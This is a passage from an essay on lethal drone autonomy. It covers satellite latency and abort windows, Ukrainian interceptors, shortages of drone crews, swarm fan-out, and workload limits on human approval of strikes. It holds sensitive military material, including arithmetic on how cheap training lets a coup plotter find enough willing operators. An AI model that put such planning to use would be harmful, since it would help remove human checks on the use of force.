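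The Air Force is now replacing that crew with an autopilot. Munguia, in *SLR*, writes that the distant crew supervise the automatic take-off or landing and can intervene at once if something goes wrong. Most Reaper crew had never launched or landed the aircraft by hand, and the Air Force planned to stop manual take-offs and landings. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that students in one July exercise landed two Reapers in North Dakota on a mission they controlled entirely by satellite. The delay was a good reason to automate the landing but not the choice of target, which stayed with the crew.

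Dogfights are a harder test, because both aircraft keep changing direction. Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots fly 12 simulated dogfights each against a computer-controlled opponent, with total delays from zero to 1.25 seconds. He scored their final positions from −1, directly in front of the enemy, to 1, directly behind. A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and the pilots often did not notice it. At 1.25 seconds, the average score fell by 0.41 in fights that began at high speed and 0.47 in those that began at low speed. In preliminary trials with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots had severe trouble controlling the aircraft and often hit the ground.

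The pilots could still get behind the opponent at the longest delay, but Thirtyacre had deliberately given them a better aircraft. If the aircraft were equal, he would expect the delayed pilot to lose. He found that a slow link hurts a pilot in much the same way as slow thinking, and that the two effects add up. He expects AI to fly dogfights eventually, though late or jammed sensor data would hurt an AI too. For aircraft that people fly, he recommends a display that predicts where the aircraft will be and software that manages its airspeed. Both would leave the pilot in charge of the attack.

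### The abort window

Latency matters differently once a weapon is in the air. The abort window is the period in which a Reaper's sensor operator can still steer a laser-guided missile away from the target. A bomb that steers itself to satellite coordinates entered before release normally cannot receive new instructions, so its abort window closes when it leaves the aircraft. An unguided bomb's window also closes at release.

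Suppose a child runs towards the target while a laser-guided missile is in flight. The video and command delays total 1.5 seconds. If, for illustration, the sensor operator takes 1.5 seconds to react and the missile needs two seconds to turn far enough away, the operator cannot divert it in time when the child appears less than five seconds before impact. With a low-orbit link, the limit would be about 3.5 seconds.

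If a missile flies for 25 seconds, as in the car-bomb strike that Clausen describes, the crew can respond to anything that happens in the first 20, but a five-second flight leaves them no time to respond. A coordinate-guided bomb that falls for 25 seconds is more dangerous to the child than either missile, because nobody can divert it after its release.

A strike in Helmand, Afghanistan, on February 26, 2019 shows how little operators can do during a missile's short flight. The crew of a surveillance drone had followed a man with a two-way radio for six hours. They waited until he was riding his motorcycle along an empty stretch of road, and a second drone fired a Hellfire missile that took about five seconds to arrive. As he reached a junction, another motorcycle carrying two adults and a toddler came the other way. The missile killed all three, and the man with the radio rode on. Connecting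 Vets' *Looser rules, more civilian deaths, a Taliban takeover* reports that nobody in the operation could do anything once the missile was in flight. A faster link might have given them one more second at most.

Latency makes it harder for an operator to stop a strike at the last moment, which mostly harms bystanders who appear late. An operator who objects to the order itself can refuse before releasing the weapon, when a delay of a second or two makes no difference.

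### Interceptor drones against incoming drones

The claim that people are too slow is most convincing in air defence. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that fly to a target and explode. Ukraine shoots many of them down with interceptor drones, which cost a few thousand dollars each and chase incoming drones to ram them or explode beside them. Interception rates peaked at around 95 percent when most Shaheds had propellers and flew at up to 185 kilometres an hour, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). Russia's newer jet-powered models reach 500 to 600 kilometres an hour.

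A third of Russia's jet drones evaded interception in October 2026 (Katola, 2026, *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*). Faster drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups from about a minute to as little as six seconds (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*).

Oleksandr Saienko, a former Ukrainian brigade commander, argues in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) that radars will have to detect drones sooner, command systems will have to classify targets automatically, and operators will get less time "until automation becomes a requirement". During a 30-second delay, a propeller drone travels about 1.5 kilometres and the fastest jet drone travels 5 kilometres.

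Ukraine made this kind of automation a priority for 2026, including terminal guidance and automatic target detection. Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* (2026) describes terminal guidance on the LITAVR, an interceptor with a top speed of 300 kilometres an hour. The software highlights a target from up to two kilometres away. The operator confirms it by eye and presses a button marked "Intercept", and the drone flies to the target by itself. The operator can still control the thrust and set off the explosive.

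If a LITAVR meets a propeller-driven Shahed head-on, they cover those two kilometres in about 15 seconds. If the target is a jet drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour, they cover the distance in nine seconds. The operator has time to press a button but not to investigate much.

Other systems leave the operator less to do. In June 2026, 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news channel, reported that a developer had automated 95 percent of an interception, from launch to destruction. Ukrainian National News reported that the system had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. The percentage doesn't show whether a person approves the kill, since a single button press could fall within the other 5 percent.

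Slow human reactions are only part of the reason jet drones get through. An interceptor that flies at 300 kilometres an hour can't catch one from behind, whether a person or software is flying it. Oleksii Kolesnyk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Euromaidan Press that conventional air-defence missiles can engage a jet drone like any other target, and that the problem is almost entirely with interceptor drones, which weren't designed for such speeds. Ukraine has since brought a jet-powered interceptor, the Alexa Spatium, into service.

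The time available also depends on when the defenders detect the drone. An air-defence soldier told the Kyiv Independent that his team had only five or six seconds to find and destroy a Shahed flying low, and that he wanted more over-the-horizon radar. Defenders have six seconds if they first detect a drone flying at 600 kilometres an hour when it is one kilometre away, and two minutes if they detect it at 20 kilometres.

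Remote pilots have also done better than we would expect from the argument about speed. The Ukrainian company Wild Hornets sells a system that lets pilots fly its Sting interceptors through a distant ground station. By July 2026, pilots had used it to destroy more than 1,000 Russian drones, according to company figures in Censor.NET's *Ukrainian Armed Forces pilots down first 1,000 Russian drones*. Some were over 500 kilometres away, and the company says the system also helps against jet drones. Ukraine approved the system for service in June, after trials at distances of up to roughly 2,000 kilometres (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine approves first NATO-standard drone control system*, 2026). Over cable, 2,000 kilometres adds only about a hundredth of a second each way, so a pilot in another country can have a quicker link than one who depends on a geostationary satellite.

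For the fastest drones, though, Saienko is probably right. If a team has six seconds, a person who must approve the shot will sometimes be too late, and the drone may kill people in a block of flats. The drone carries nobody, so the main danger of firing automatically is hitting a friendly aircraft, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. Ukraine's president said in August that combat aircraft had become the main protection against jet drones, so software that targets fast jets may operate near Ukrainian pilots.

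### Strikes on people

The side carrying out a planned drone strike on a person usually sets its own deadline, whereas the defenders of a city must respond to an incoming drone before it arrives. Campo writes that crews can spend days or longer on a chosen target. According to Thompson, they have minutes or hours even when a target turns up during a mission. The crew in Helmand had six hours and chose when to fire.

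Policy has often been the reason strikes on people became fast. A drone operator told Connecting Vets that every strike in Afghanistan had once needed a four-star general's approval, and that crews often lost targets while they waited. Under the first Trump administration, battalion and brigade commanders could approve strikes, and the process got much quicker. One member of a drone team was told "we killed a guy" when he returned from collecting his laundry, less than 15 minutes after he had left.

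During the war against Islamic State, lawyers, air controllers and others in a Baghdad operations centre voted on strikes by holding up table-tennis paddles, green for yes and red for no. The commander authorised a strike when every paddle was green. Anyone could object, but the vote sometimes took only seconds, which left hardly any time to find a reason to. In many of those cases, the military could have given them more time without letting an incoming missile through.

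Slow approval of strikes can also get people killed. In 2016 the Taliban surrounded an American Special Forces team in Afghanistan, and commanders watching by drone refused to clear air strikes because they couldn't see gunfire coming from the buildings. Several hours passed before any aircraft attacked, and a soldier, Matthew McClintock, died in the fighting. An air controller who was listening blamed poor understanding of the rules of engagement. Clearer rules might have solved that problem, but faster reactions or a weapon that picked its own targets would not have.

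The car bomb that Clausen describes is a less clear-cut case. The human crew decided in time for their missile to hit the vehicle about a mile from the troops, roughly a minute before it would have reached them. A satellite delay of 1.5 seconds would have used up very little of that minute. But if the crew had spotted the vehicle two minutes later, they would have been too late, so a machine's speed could save lives in some attacks on people. In these attacks, as in air defence, somebody else sets the deadline, and they are a poor model for operations in which a crew follows a man for six hours.

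Automation built for air defence may be hard to confine to that use. Ukraine's defence ministry says the Alexa Spatium can also attack helicopters and ground targets, according to the Kyiv Independent. Helicopters have crews, and there are often people at ground targets. If an army let such an aircraft fire without an operator's approval to catch jet drones, it would need a separate restriction requiring approval for all other targets, and a commander might be able to lift that restriction.

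## Shortages of trained operators

Even with a perfect link, a remotely operated drone needs a trained operator, and armed forces have often had too few. Some people argue that drones will therefore have to work without operators.

### The people behind one patrol

The US Air Force counts its drone operations in combat air patrols. One patrol keeps an aircraft over an area around the clock and normally uses four drones, with one on station, one on its way to replace it and two in maintenance. A Predator or Reaper patrol also took 186 people, according to The National Interest's *What?*:

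- 59 launched, landed and repaired the drones at airfields near the war zone.
- 45 worked at a base in the United States, flying the drones by satellite.
- 82 studied the video at other sites across the country.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives a slightly lower figure, about 170 people per patrol. For the Global Hawk, a high-flying surveillance drone, it gives about 260, including some 160 image analysts. At 186 people each, the 65 patrols the Pentagon eventually demanded would need about 12,000 people.

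Only two of the 186, the pilot and sensor operator on shift, can physically hold back or divert a missile. Analysts are the largest group, so an air force that is short of people can reduce its staffing needs far more by automating video analysis than by automating firing. The crew would still decide whether to fire, but would depend more on software to identify what is in the video.

### How the US Air Force ran short of crews

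Most early Predator pilots were hand-picked volunteers. As demand grew in the mid-2000s, the Air Force began taking pilots from crewed aircraft against their will and promised to send them back after four years. Some were still flying drones after six or seven. They worked 12-hour shifts six days a week. In late 2005 or early 2006, a group of crews booed their commander at a meeting.

Commanders had not routinely told crews what their missions were for. The reforms that followed included fuller briefings. One Predator commander told Air Force historians that his crews now "force the units to tell us why we are there", The National Interest reports. He wanted to motivate crews, not to encourage refusals, but crews that ask about a mission's purpose are also better placed to object to it.

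In 2008 an Air Force study recommended ten pilots per patrol. Squadrons instead operated with between 7 and 8.5, according to *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Farrell, 2016), testimony from a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. By February 2016 squadrons had 9.4 pilots per patrol. Officials thought even ten was probably too few, because the study had left out some of the work.

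Many drone pilots flew six or seven days in a row, for up to 13 hours a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Don't Fear the Reaper*. The Air Force needed them on missions and could spare few to teach, so it trained about 190 new pilots a year when it needed 300. GAO found that in March 2015 the Air Force's training squadrons at Holloman Air Force Base had 63 percent of their planned staff.

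The Air Force tried many ways to relieve its shortage of drone pilots. It created a separate career for them in 2010, and in 2015 the Pentagon let it fly 60 patrols instead of 65. It also moved work to the Air National Guard and hired contractors, according to GAO (2017). It raised the top retention bonus from $25,000 to $35,000 a year. In 2016 its combat command asked for $3 billion to double the number of pilots and sensor operators and buy 75 more Reapers, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

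The results appear in GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020).

| Position | Date | Authorised | Filled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | August 2015 | 1,168 | 908 | 22% |
| Pilots | September 2019 | 1,652 | 1,320 | 20% |
| Sensor operators | September 2019 | 1,277 | 919 | 28% |
| Pilot instructors at Holloman | September 2019 | 147 | 110 | 25% |
| Sensor operator instructors at Holloman | September 2019 | 141 | 82 | 42% |

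The number of pilots grew by 45 percent in four years, but the shortage hardly changed because the Air Force kept adding positions. Departures made it worse. Air Combat Command assumed it would have to replace about 30 percent of its drone pilots every year, and contractors were offering experienced sensor operators more than $100,000. As crew members left, the remaining instructors had more work, and some of them left too.

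Extra pay may have helped the Air Force keep sensor operators. In 2017, 42 percent of those finishing their first enlistment reenlisted. By May 2019, after the Air Force had introduced new payments, 64 percent did. But senior sensor operators told GAO that the bonuses were too small to affect their decision.

Overwork may have made it harder for crews to refuse a strike. Air Force rules require crew members who have not rested properly to say so and stay out of the cockpit. Health officials at one base said that drone crews often misreported how much rest they got, and some crew members said they did so because they did not want their work to fall on colleagues. Someone who keeps working when the rules require them to stop may be even less willing to refuse a doubtful strike.

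In 10 of GAO's 14 focus groups, participants said that some crew members had not understood at first that the job involved killing. One participant said people learned what this meant emotionally on their first day at Holloman, when they already had their wings and it was too late. Many trainees there may therefore have already felt committed when Colonel Hoehn offered to let them leave.

By June 2024 the shortage had ended, and the Air Force had enough people to give its drone squadrons regular breaks from combat, a policy it had approved in 2017. Officials told GAO that this was due to lower staffing requirements and high retention. Scharre had told The Washington Times (2020) that the Air Force had had ample time to build up its crews, which suggests that the shortage was partly a result of the Air Force's priorities.

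### Recruitment in Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine's drone production has grown faster than its supply of pilots. Molloy reports that Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, and that the armed forces were using more than 200,000 drones a month. "We have drones waiting for pilots, not the other way around," said Robert Brovdi, who commands the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military. *15,000 new vacancies in the Unmanned Systems Forces*, a notice from Rarog, one of his units, says half the vacancies were for civilian specialties.

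The campaign aimed to double the branch to 30,000 people. It was open to soldiers who were wounded or absent without leave, and to men hiding from the conscription office, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine's Drone Forces Will Be Double-Trouble for Russia*. Brovdi wanted only volunteers, and ArmyInform's *From regiments to brigades* (2025) quotes him as seeking to expand the branch from 2 to 5 percent of Ukraine's forces.

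Army Technology reported that in April 2026 the defence ministry was again seeking 15,000 people for drone units. *Second drone brigade in two months* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that by September Ukraine was forming its second new drone brigade of the year. Some foreigners who had come to fight on the ground were learning to fly FPV drones instead, according to *Foreign volunteers retrain as drone operators as Ukraine's battlefield changes* (Katola, 2026).

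Russia is recruiting on a larger scale. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said that Russian drone forces grew from about 80,000 troops in January 2026 to 101,000 in early April, and that Moscow wanted 165,000 by the end of the year (Long War Journal, *Russian Shahed drone maker recruiting for new unmanned systems brigade*, 2026). These are an enemy's estimates, but they are broadly consistent with leaked Russian documents. IStories' *Russia Aims to Recruit 80,000 Contract Soldiers for Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026) reports that, according to those documents, the defence ministry planned to add 78,800 people in 2026. Of these, 58,000 would be students, graduates of drone courses, former aviation personnel and women with relevant training.

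Russia offers student drone recruits high pay by local standards. A university in Vladivostok offered at least 5.5 million roubles (about $68,000) for the first year, plus 2.5 million after training, according to Reuters' *Russia woos students for its drone forces in Ukraine* (2026). Interest may have been low. A pro-Kremlin blogger cited in United24 Media's *Underperforming Students Become the Backbone of Russia's Drone Recruitment Drive* said fewer than 2,000 students had signed contracts.

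Training is another limit, according to Long War Journal's *Russian military launches recruitment drive for drone units* (2026). Russia aimed to train 70,000 drone personnel in 2026, according to DroneXL (2026). But in December 2025 the schools on the ministry's list for the first stage of training could take only about 1,600 people at once. At that capacity, they could train 58,000 recruits in a year only if each stayed no more than about ten days. Russia may have added places since, and many recruits will do other jobs, but a long course for everyone looks impossible.

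The Russian contracts also make refusal dangerous. Recruiters promise students a single year far from the front, but IStories reports that the contracts are indefinite, that recruits cannot cancel them, and that commanders can move an operator to the infantry at any time. A commander could punish a refusal by transferring the operator to an assault unit, without proving in court that the order was lawful.

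### Operators as targets

Russia and Ukraine try to kill each other's drone crews. One Ukrainian operator said in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) that a pilot is much harder to replace than a drone. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone organisation, typically attacks Ukrainian drone teams and supply lines, according to *Inside Rubicon* (2026), a study by the American think tank FPRI. Rubicon pays its members about as much as special forces, and at first it could choose its recruits carefully. Ukraine's Brovdi made Russian crews a priority target soon after he took command, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just declared open season on Russia's drone nests*.

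There appears to be no reliable public count of operators killed, so it is hard to tell how many recruits replace losses and how many enlarge the force.

These losses give an army a reason to keep pilots away from the front, but the pilots can still control the drones from farther back. Ukrainian pilots have already shot down Russian drones from hundreds of kilometres away. A pilot at that distance is harder to find and can still refuse to fire.

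### What each remedy does to refusal

An army short of operators can train more people, make drones easier to fly, or give each operator more drones.

Training more operators best preserves the power to refuse, because a larger drone force then needs the consent of more crews. It also gives a commander more substitutes for any one operator, so a lone refusal is less likely to stop a strike. But the commander can't quickly replace a large group. According to GAO, training a Reaper crew takes about a year, so if half the crews refused to fly, the Air Force could not replace them with new trainees for many months.

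CSIS found that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in as little as 30 minutes to one day, where they once needed extensive flight hours. This probably does not mean that a complete novice can carry out a whole mission after half an hour, since a pilot often still has to fly the drone to the target area, and drone schools teach both manual flying and the autonomous modes.

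The operator can still refuse to mark a target, but his refusal counts for less because almost any soldier can take his place.

Suppose a plotter needs 20 pilots at once and has 30 who can fly by hand. If 12 of them (40 percent) refuse, he has 18, which is too few. Now suppose the drones are so simple that any of 1,000 soldiers could learn to use them in a day. Even if 900 of them (90 percent) refuse, he still has 100 pilots, five times as many as he needs.

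If flying takes a day to learn rather than months, the plotter can also pick his most loyal soldiers and then train them, instead of having to win over people who already know how to fly.

Some protection remains, because the plotter still has to find the willing 100 without any of the other 900 reporting him. If his operators unexpectedly refuse during a coup, even a day's delay to train replacements could defeat it. He can avoid that delay by training loyal soldiers in advance, and a one-day course attracts less attention than a year at a flying school.

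Giving each operator more drones reduces the number of people who have to agree in the first place.

### Whether a shortage forces autonomy

The American case suggests that a shortage of operators does not force a military to let drones choose their own targets. The US Air Force was short of drone crews for more than a decade. It responded mainly by recruiting, paying people to stay and flying fewer patrols, and people were still choosing the targets when the shortage ended.

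An army can also pursue autonomy without an obvious shortage of recruits, as Russia has. Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of its Security Council, said that more than 400,000 people had signed up for military service in 2025, according to Reuters. He had reason to exaggerate, and skilled pilots may still have been scarce. But Russia was using V2U drones with no control link while it planned to recruit tens of thousands of drone personnel. Jamming explains the lack of a link at least as well as a pilot shortage does.

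Ukraine is the strongest case for the claim. Officials there told CSIS that they wanted autonomous systems to replace soldiers in direct combat, which CSIS calls an existential necessity because Russia has so many more people. Ukraine can't reduce its workload as the United States could by flying five fewer patrols, because Russia decides how often to attack. Even so, Ukraine has enlarged its drone forces while buying guidance software, and its policy still leaves the decision to strike with a person.

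A shortage of skilled pilots is a good reason to let software fly the drones, but a much weaker reason to let it choose targets, because approving a target takes little labour. Ukraine's 200,000 drones a month come to about 6,700 a day. If all of them flew strike missions and a person spent one minute approving each target, the work would take about 111 hours a day, which 14 people could cover in eight-hour shifts. Finding the targets takes far longer, and one minute is too short to investigate a doubtful one. At ten minutes each, the army would need about 140 people, still less than 1 percent of the 15,000 it was trying to recruit.

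## One operator directing many vehicles

An operator's span of control is the number of vehicles he directs at once. For FPV drones in Ukraine it is usually one at most, since three to six people work on a single strike. If one person could direct 20 drones, an army short of pilots would need far fewer. Whether he could still decide on every strike depends on how often the drones need a decision, how long each decision takes and how many decisions he faces at once.

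### Drones launched together and drones that cooperate

An army can launch 100 drones at once, each with its own route and target, and none of them will react if the enemy shoots another down. In a swarm, the drones share information and divide the work. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe software that works out which drone is best placed to continue a mission, based on its location, payload and chances of survival. They help develop such software at Swarmer, a company whose products Ukraine uses in combat.

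Many early demonstrations were closer to mass launches. The US Navy's LOCUST trials used choreographed manoeuvres, and its SWARM trials had about a dozen autonomous boats perform very simple ones, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*. In 2017 the Chinese state company CETC announced that it had flown 119 small fixed-wing drones together. That number doesn't show how many people directed the drones or whether anyone could have approved 119 separate strikes.

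In a choreographed launch, people choose every target beforehand, but in a swarm, software may send a drone to a different target in mid-flight. If the operator has already approved both targets, he loses little control. If the drones have just found the new target, somebody has to decide whether to strike it, and that takes time.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of robots one person can manage "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed it as a way to measure how much of a user's attention a robot takes up. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define the two quantities it depends on. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction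 time is how long he then needs to get it working well again. The formula is:

vehicles per operator ≈ neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can fly by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. While it flies by itself, the operator has time to attend to four others, so he can manage 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 drones. If a better autopilot lets each drone fly alone for ten minutes, the formula gives 41.

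These figures are upper limits, because the formula assumes that no drone ever has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that a person can solve only one complex problem at a time. If two drones need him at once, one waits. A drone also waits if he hasn't noticed that it needs him. They add the waiting time to the interaction time, so if each drone in the first example waits 15 seconds, the limit falls from five to three:

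60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 3

Cummings and Mitchell tested this with a simulation in which one person supervised four drones sent to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, but the operator had to change their plans when something unexpected happened and, in some cases, arm and fire their weapons. Accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number of drones one person could control by up to 67 percent. The drones waited mainly because operators lost track of the situation. When the software acted unless the operator objected, the reduction was only 36 percent.

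An army that wants each operator to direct more drones therefore has a reason to choose an opt-out veto, since the drones then spend less time waiting for the operator.

Most experiments have found that one person can manage only a small number of vehicles. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes user studies by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight per person. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which people controlled between one and 12 drones. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone fleets on inspection work, estimated that each drone would need the pilot's attention about every 263 seconds, and that taking manual control would last 38 seconds. If every interruption lasted that long, one pilot could manage about seven drones. Many interruptions were shorter, and the researchers tested fleets of five, 10 and 15.

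The number of vehicles one operator can direct depends on the task and the software. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that the older models are too optimistic, partly because they mix up what a robot can do with how people behave. The basic formula also assumes that the robots work independently, so it suits swarms badly, where an operator can give one command to 50 drones and let them divide the work. This saves him a great deal of time on flying and searching, but it doesn't help him determine whether the man in a particular video is a soldier.

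### Twenty drones and 45 seconds for each decision

For strikes, a more useful calculation is the share of the operator's time that the decisions take up. Suppose he directs 20 drones. Each raises one strike decision every ten minutes, and he needs 45 seconds to look at the target and approve or refuse it. In ten minutes, or 600 seconds, he faces 20 × 45 = 900 seconds of work:

900 ÷ 600 = 150%

The operator can deal with about 13 of the 20 decisions that arrive every ten minutes. If the rest wait, the queue grows by almost seven in that time. After an hour it contains 40 decisions, and a new one waits half an hour.

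| Drones | Time for each decision | Share of the operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 seconds | 68% |
| 13 | 45 seconds | 98% |
| 20 | 45 seconds | 150% |
| 20 | 20 seconds | 67% |
| 100 | 45 seconds | 750% |

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that standard, the operator should direct at most nine drones.

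Another problem is that decisions can bunch together. If they arrive at random, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 47 seconds with nine drones. With 13 drones, the average wait eventually rises to almost 15 minutes, even though the operator still has slightly more time than the work requires. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper about robots learning to handle objects, estimates that one person looking after ten such robots would be busy between 8.5 and 31 percent of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once.

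When an operator's workload passes 100 percent, some decisions have to wait, lapse, be made in batches or pass to software. Waiting is harmless if the target is a bridge, but a lorry may be gone in half an hour. If decisions lapse under opt-in firing, the commander loses those strikes, but under an opt-out veto, six or seven strikes go ahead unexamined every ten minutes. Approving targets in batches saves time but makes it harder to refuse a single one. If software decides, the operator can't refuse a strike after launching the drones.

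The operator can also hurry. If he spends 20 seconds on each decision, the time press reports gave for Lavender's targets, his load falls to a seemingly manageable 67 percent. He still approves every strike, so a count of approvals would show no difference, but he has less than half as much time to find a reason to refuse.

A second operator would reduce the load to 75 percent each, and a third to 50 percent. An army could often supply the extra people, since approving targets takes little labour. The overload comes from the decision to give one person 20 drones, so it is a good argument for giving each operator fewer. It only weakly supports letting software choose the targets, unless the decisions come too fast for any reasonable number of people to make.

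An operator's workload can also change during a mission, as drones crash or another unit's drones join his. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour. Adding two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight consistently lowered it. Software could easily report a missing drone, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge, so the task measures attention and doesn't model real work. Still, it suggests an operator may do worst just after a large group of drones joins his.

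### The OFFSET trials

The published field trials with the most vehicles per operator come from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It ended with an exercise in November 2021 at a mock town of about 45 buildings at Fort Campbell, Tennessee. Two teams took part, each with its own software.

The Northrop Grumman team had one operator direct 174 vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes how he sketched areas and routes on a map and assigned the vehicles "tactics", such as scanning a district from above, rather than steering any of them individually. Software then divided each tactic into tasks and distributed them among the vehicles. In one example, he deployed all the available vehicles with nine tactics and 14 marks on the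 map.

The ratio of 174 vehicles to one operator leaves out most of the people involved. A swarm commander decided what to do next, and the operator turned those decisions into commands. An engineer monitored the network and the condition of the vehicles, while a field officer and eight or nine helpers launched, recovered and repaired them. The whole team had about 13 or 14 vehicles per person.

The trial also involved very little fighting. The weapons were Bluetooth transmitters that stood for payloads such as anti-personnel charges, and the enemies were printed markers. Errors in sensing and navigation often stopped the ground vehicles from attacking or entering buildings, so the team mostly did surveillance. The commander chose courses of action, but the trial did not test whether one person could judge 174 vehicles' targets. Taranta and colleagues also give a design example in which a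 vehicle detects a danger it cannot escape, breaks off its movement and engages the threat, which would mean firing without a person's approval.

A team led by Raytheon BBN measured its swarm commander's workload. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports that the estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says the overload lasted three to five minutes at a time, typically in very stressful situations. One period of overload occurred on a day with 29-mile-an-hour winds.

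This is good evidence that one person can keep more than 100 vehicles busy. The commander chose from ready-made "plays" and adjusted them to the situation. His workload rose while he prepared a play and fell sharply once he had issued it. Starting a plan that the team had written beforehand hardly changed his workload, because he only had to press a button.

The method works because people make most of the decisions in advance. Adams argues that one person can supervise so many vehicles if each needs him less than once every ten minutes. If each of 100 vehicles needed a 45-second strike decision every ten minutes, the commander would have seven and a half times as much work as he could do. A few minutes of overload are also more serious in a strike than in a search, because a commander who falls behind while approving targets may kill the wrong people rather than just miss something.

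### Orchestrator, LUCAS and Swarmer

The Pentagon now wants software that lets one person direct many kinds of drone. In January 2026 it launched a prize worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes software that translates a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for machines. Companies compete in increasingly difficult rounds, and those that fail one drop out.

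In such a system, a supervising program breaks the operator's intention into tasks and assigns each vehicle a role. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes research on the same arrangement for teams of underwater vehicles.

Orders are easy to give in plain language, but it is then harder to tell who selected the target. Suppose an officer says, "Stop any military lorries reaching the bridge before noon." He has set a purpose, a place and a deadline, but he hasn't chosen a lorry. The software could show him each lorry it finds and ask for approval, or it could treat his order as approval for all of them, in which case he could refuse only by not giving the order.

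Lieutenant General Frank Donovan directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, one of the prize's sponsors. He said in the announcement that the human is "the ethical decision maker" and must always understand what the system is doing and why. But an operator can understand a strike without having the power to stop it. Donovan also wants operations to move at greater "speed and tempo", which leaves operators less time to understand them.

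Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which relays a Pentagon announcement, reports that the programme had advanced by November 19. The results will become public when the challenge ends. Neither announcement gives a number of vehicles per operator or explains who approves each strike.

A demonstration of a Scout AI product, described by NextGen Defense, shows how such a mission might run. The system confirmed a person's orders and sent ground vehicles to hidden positions. The vehicles launched drones to look for the target, and once the drones had found it, one "moved in for the kill" while another watched. According to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*, the software keeps a human operator "in the loop for supervision". If supervision means only that he can watch and step in, then after giving the order he can no longer prevent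 the strike by doing nothing.

Shield AI, another American company, is adding its Hivemind software to LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that costs about $35,000 and copies the Iranian Shahed. According to SOFX's *Pentagon Taps Shield AI to Power LUCAS Drone Swarms With Hivemind Software* (2026), the Pentagon planned a demonstration with 10 or more drones under one operator in the second half of 2026. It is unclear whether the demonstration has taken place. LUCAS had already flown in combat against Iran, but in March the Pentagon's chief technology officer said only dozens existed.

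Shield AI says the drones can "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", while one operator keeps command authority over the swarm. Both statements can be true if the drones decide only how to fly. SOFX describes them rerouting when air defences destroy some of them, which doesn't require choosing a target. But "command authority" could also mean that the operator starts the attack and can call it off, while the drones select the targets.

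The Trump administration requested $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 budget, up from $225 million the year before, Army Times reports. Congress may grant a different amount, but drones bought on that scale would be hard to use with one pilot each.

Swarmer has by far the most experience in war. Fink and Westlake write that its software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024, and that the operator assesses the information, confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage. They don't say how many of those missions involved more than one drone, and Defense One wrote in January 2026 that Ukrainian units operate one drone at a time.

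They also write that the drones can keep navigating and dividing tasks when jamming disrupts communications. The operator keeps the final decision only if he approved any target before the link failed. Fink and Westlake warn that there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence after that.

| Trial or programme | Vehicles per operator | Who approves each strike |
|---|---|---|
| OFFSET, Northrop Grumman team | 174 | A separate commander chose the actions; weapons were simulated |
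| OFFSET, Raytheon BBN team | More than 100 | One commander chose the plays |
| Auterion's test in Florida | 3 | The operator |
| Orchestrator | Not published | Not specified |
| LUCAS with Hivemind | 10 or more planned | Not specified; the operator keeps "command authority" |
| Swarmer in Ukraine | Not published | The operator, according to the developers |

Other companies' announcements are similarly vague. In June 2026 the Israeli firm Aeronautics said it had demonstrated one operator controlling several aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. The largest numbers in the table come from trials without real weapons. The operator controlled three drones in the only live-fire test with a published drone count and a clear account of who authorised the strikes.

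### When one person can approve every strike

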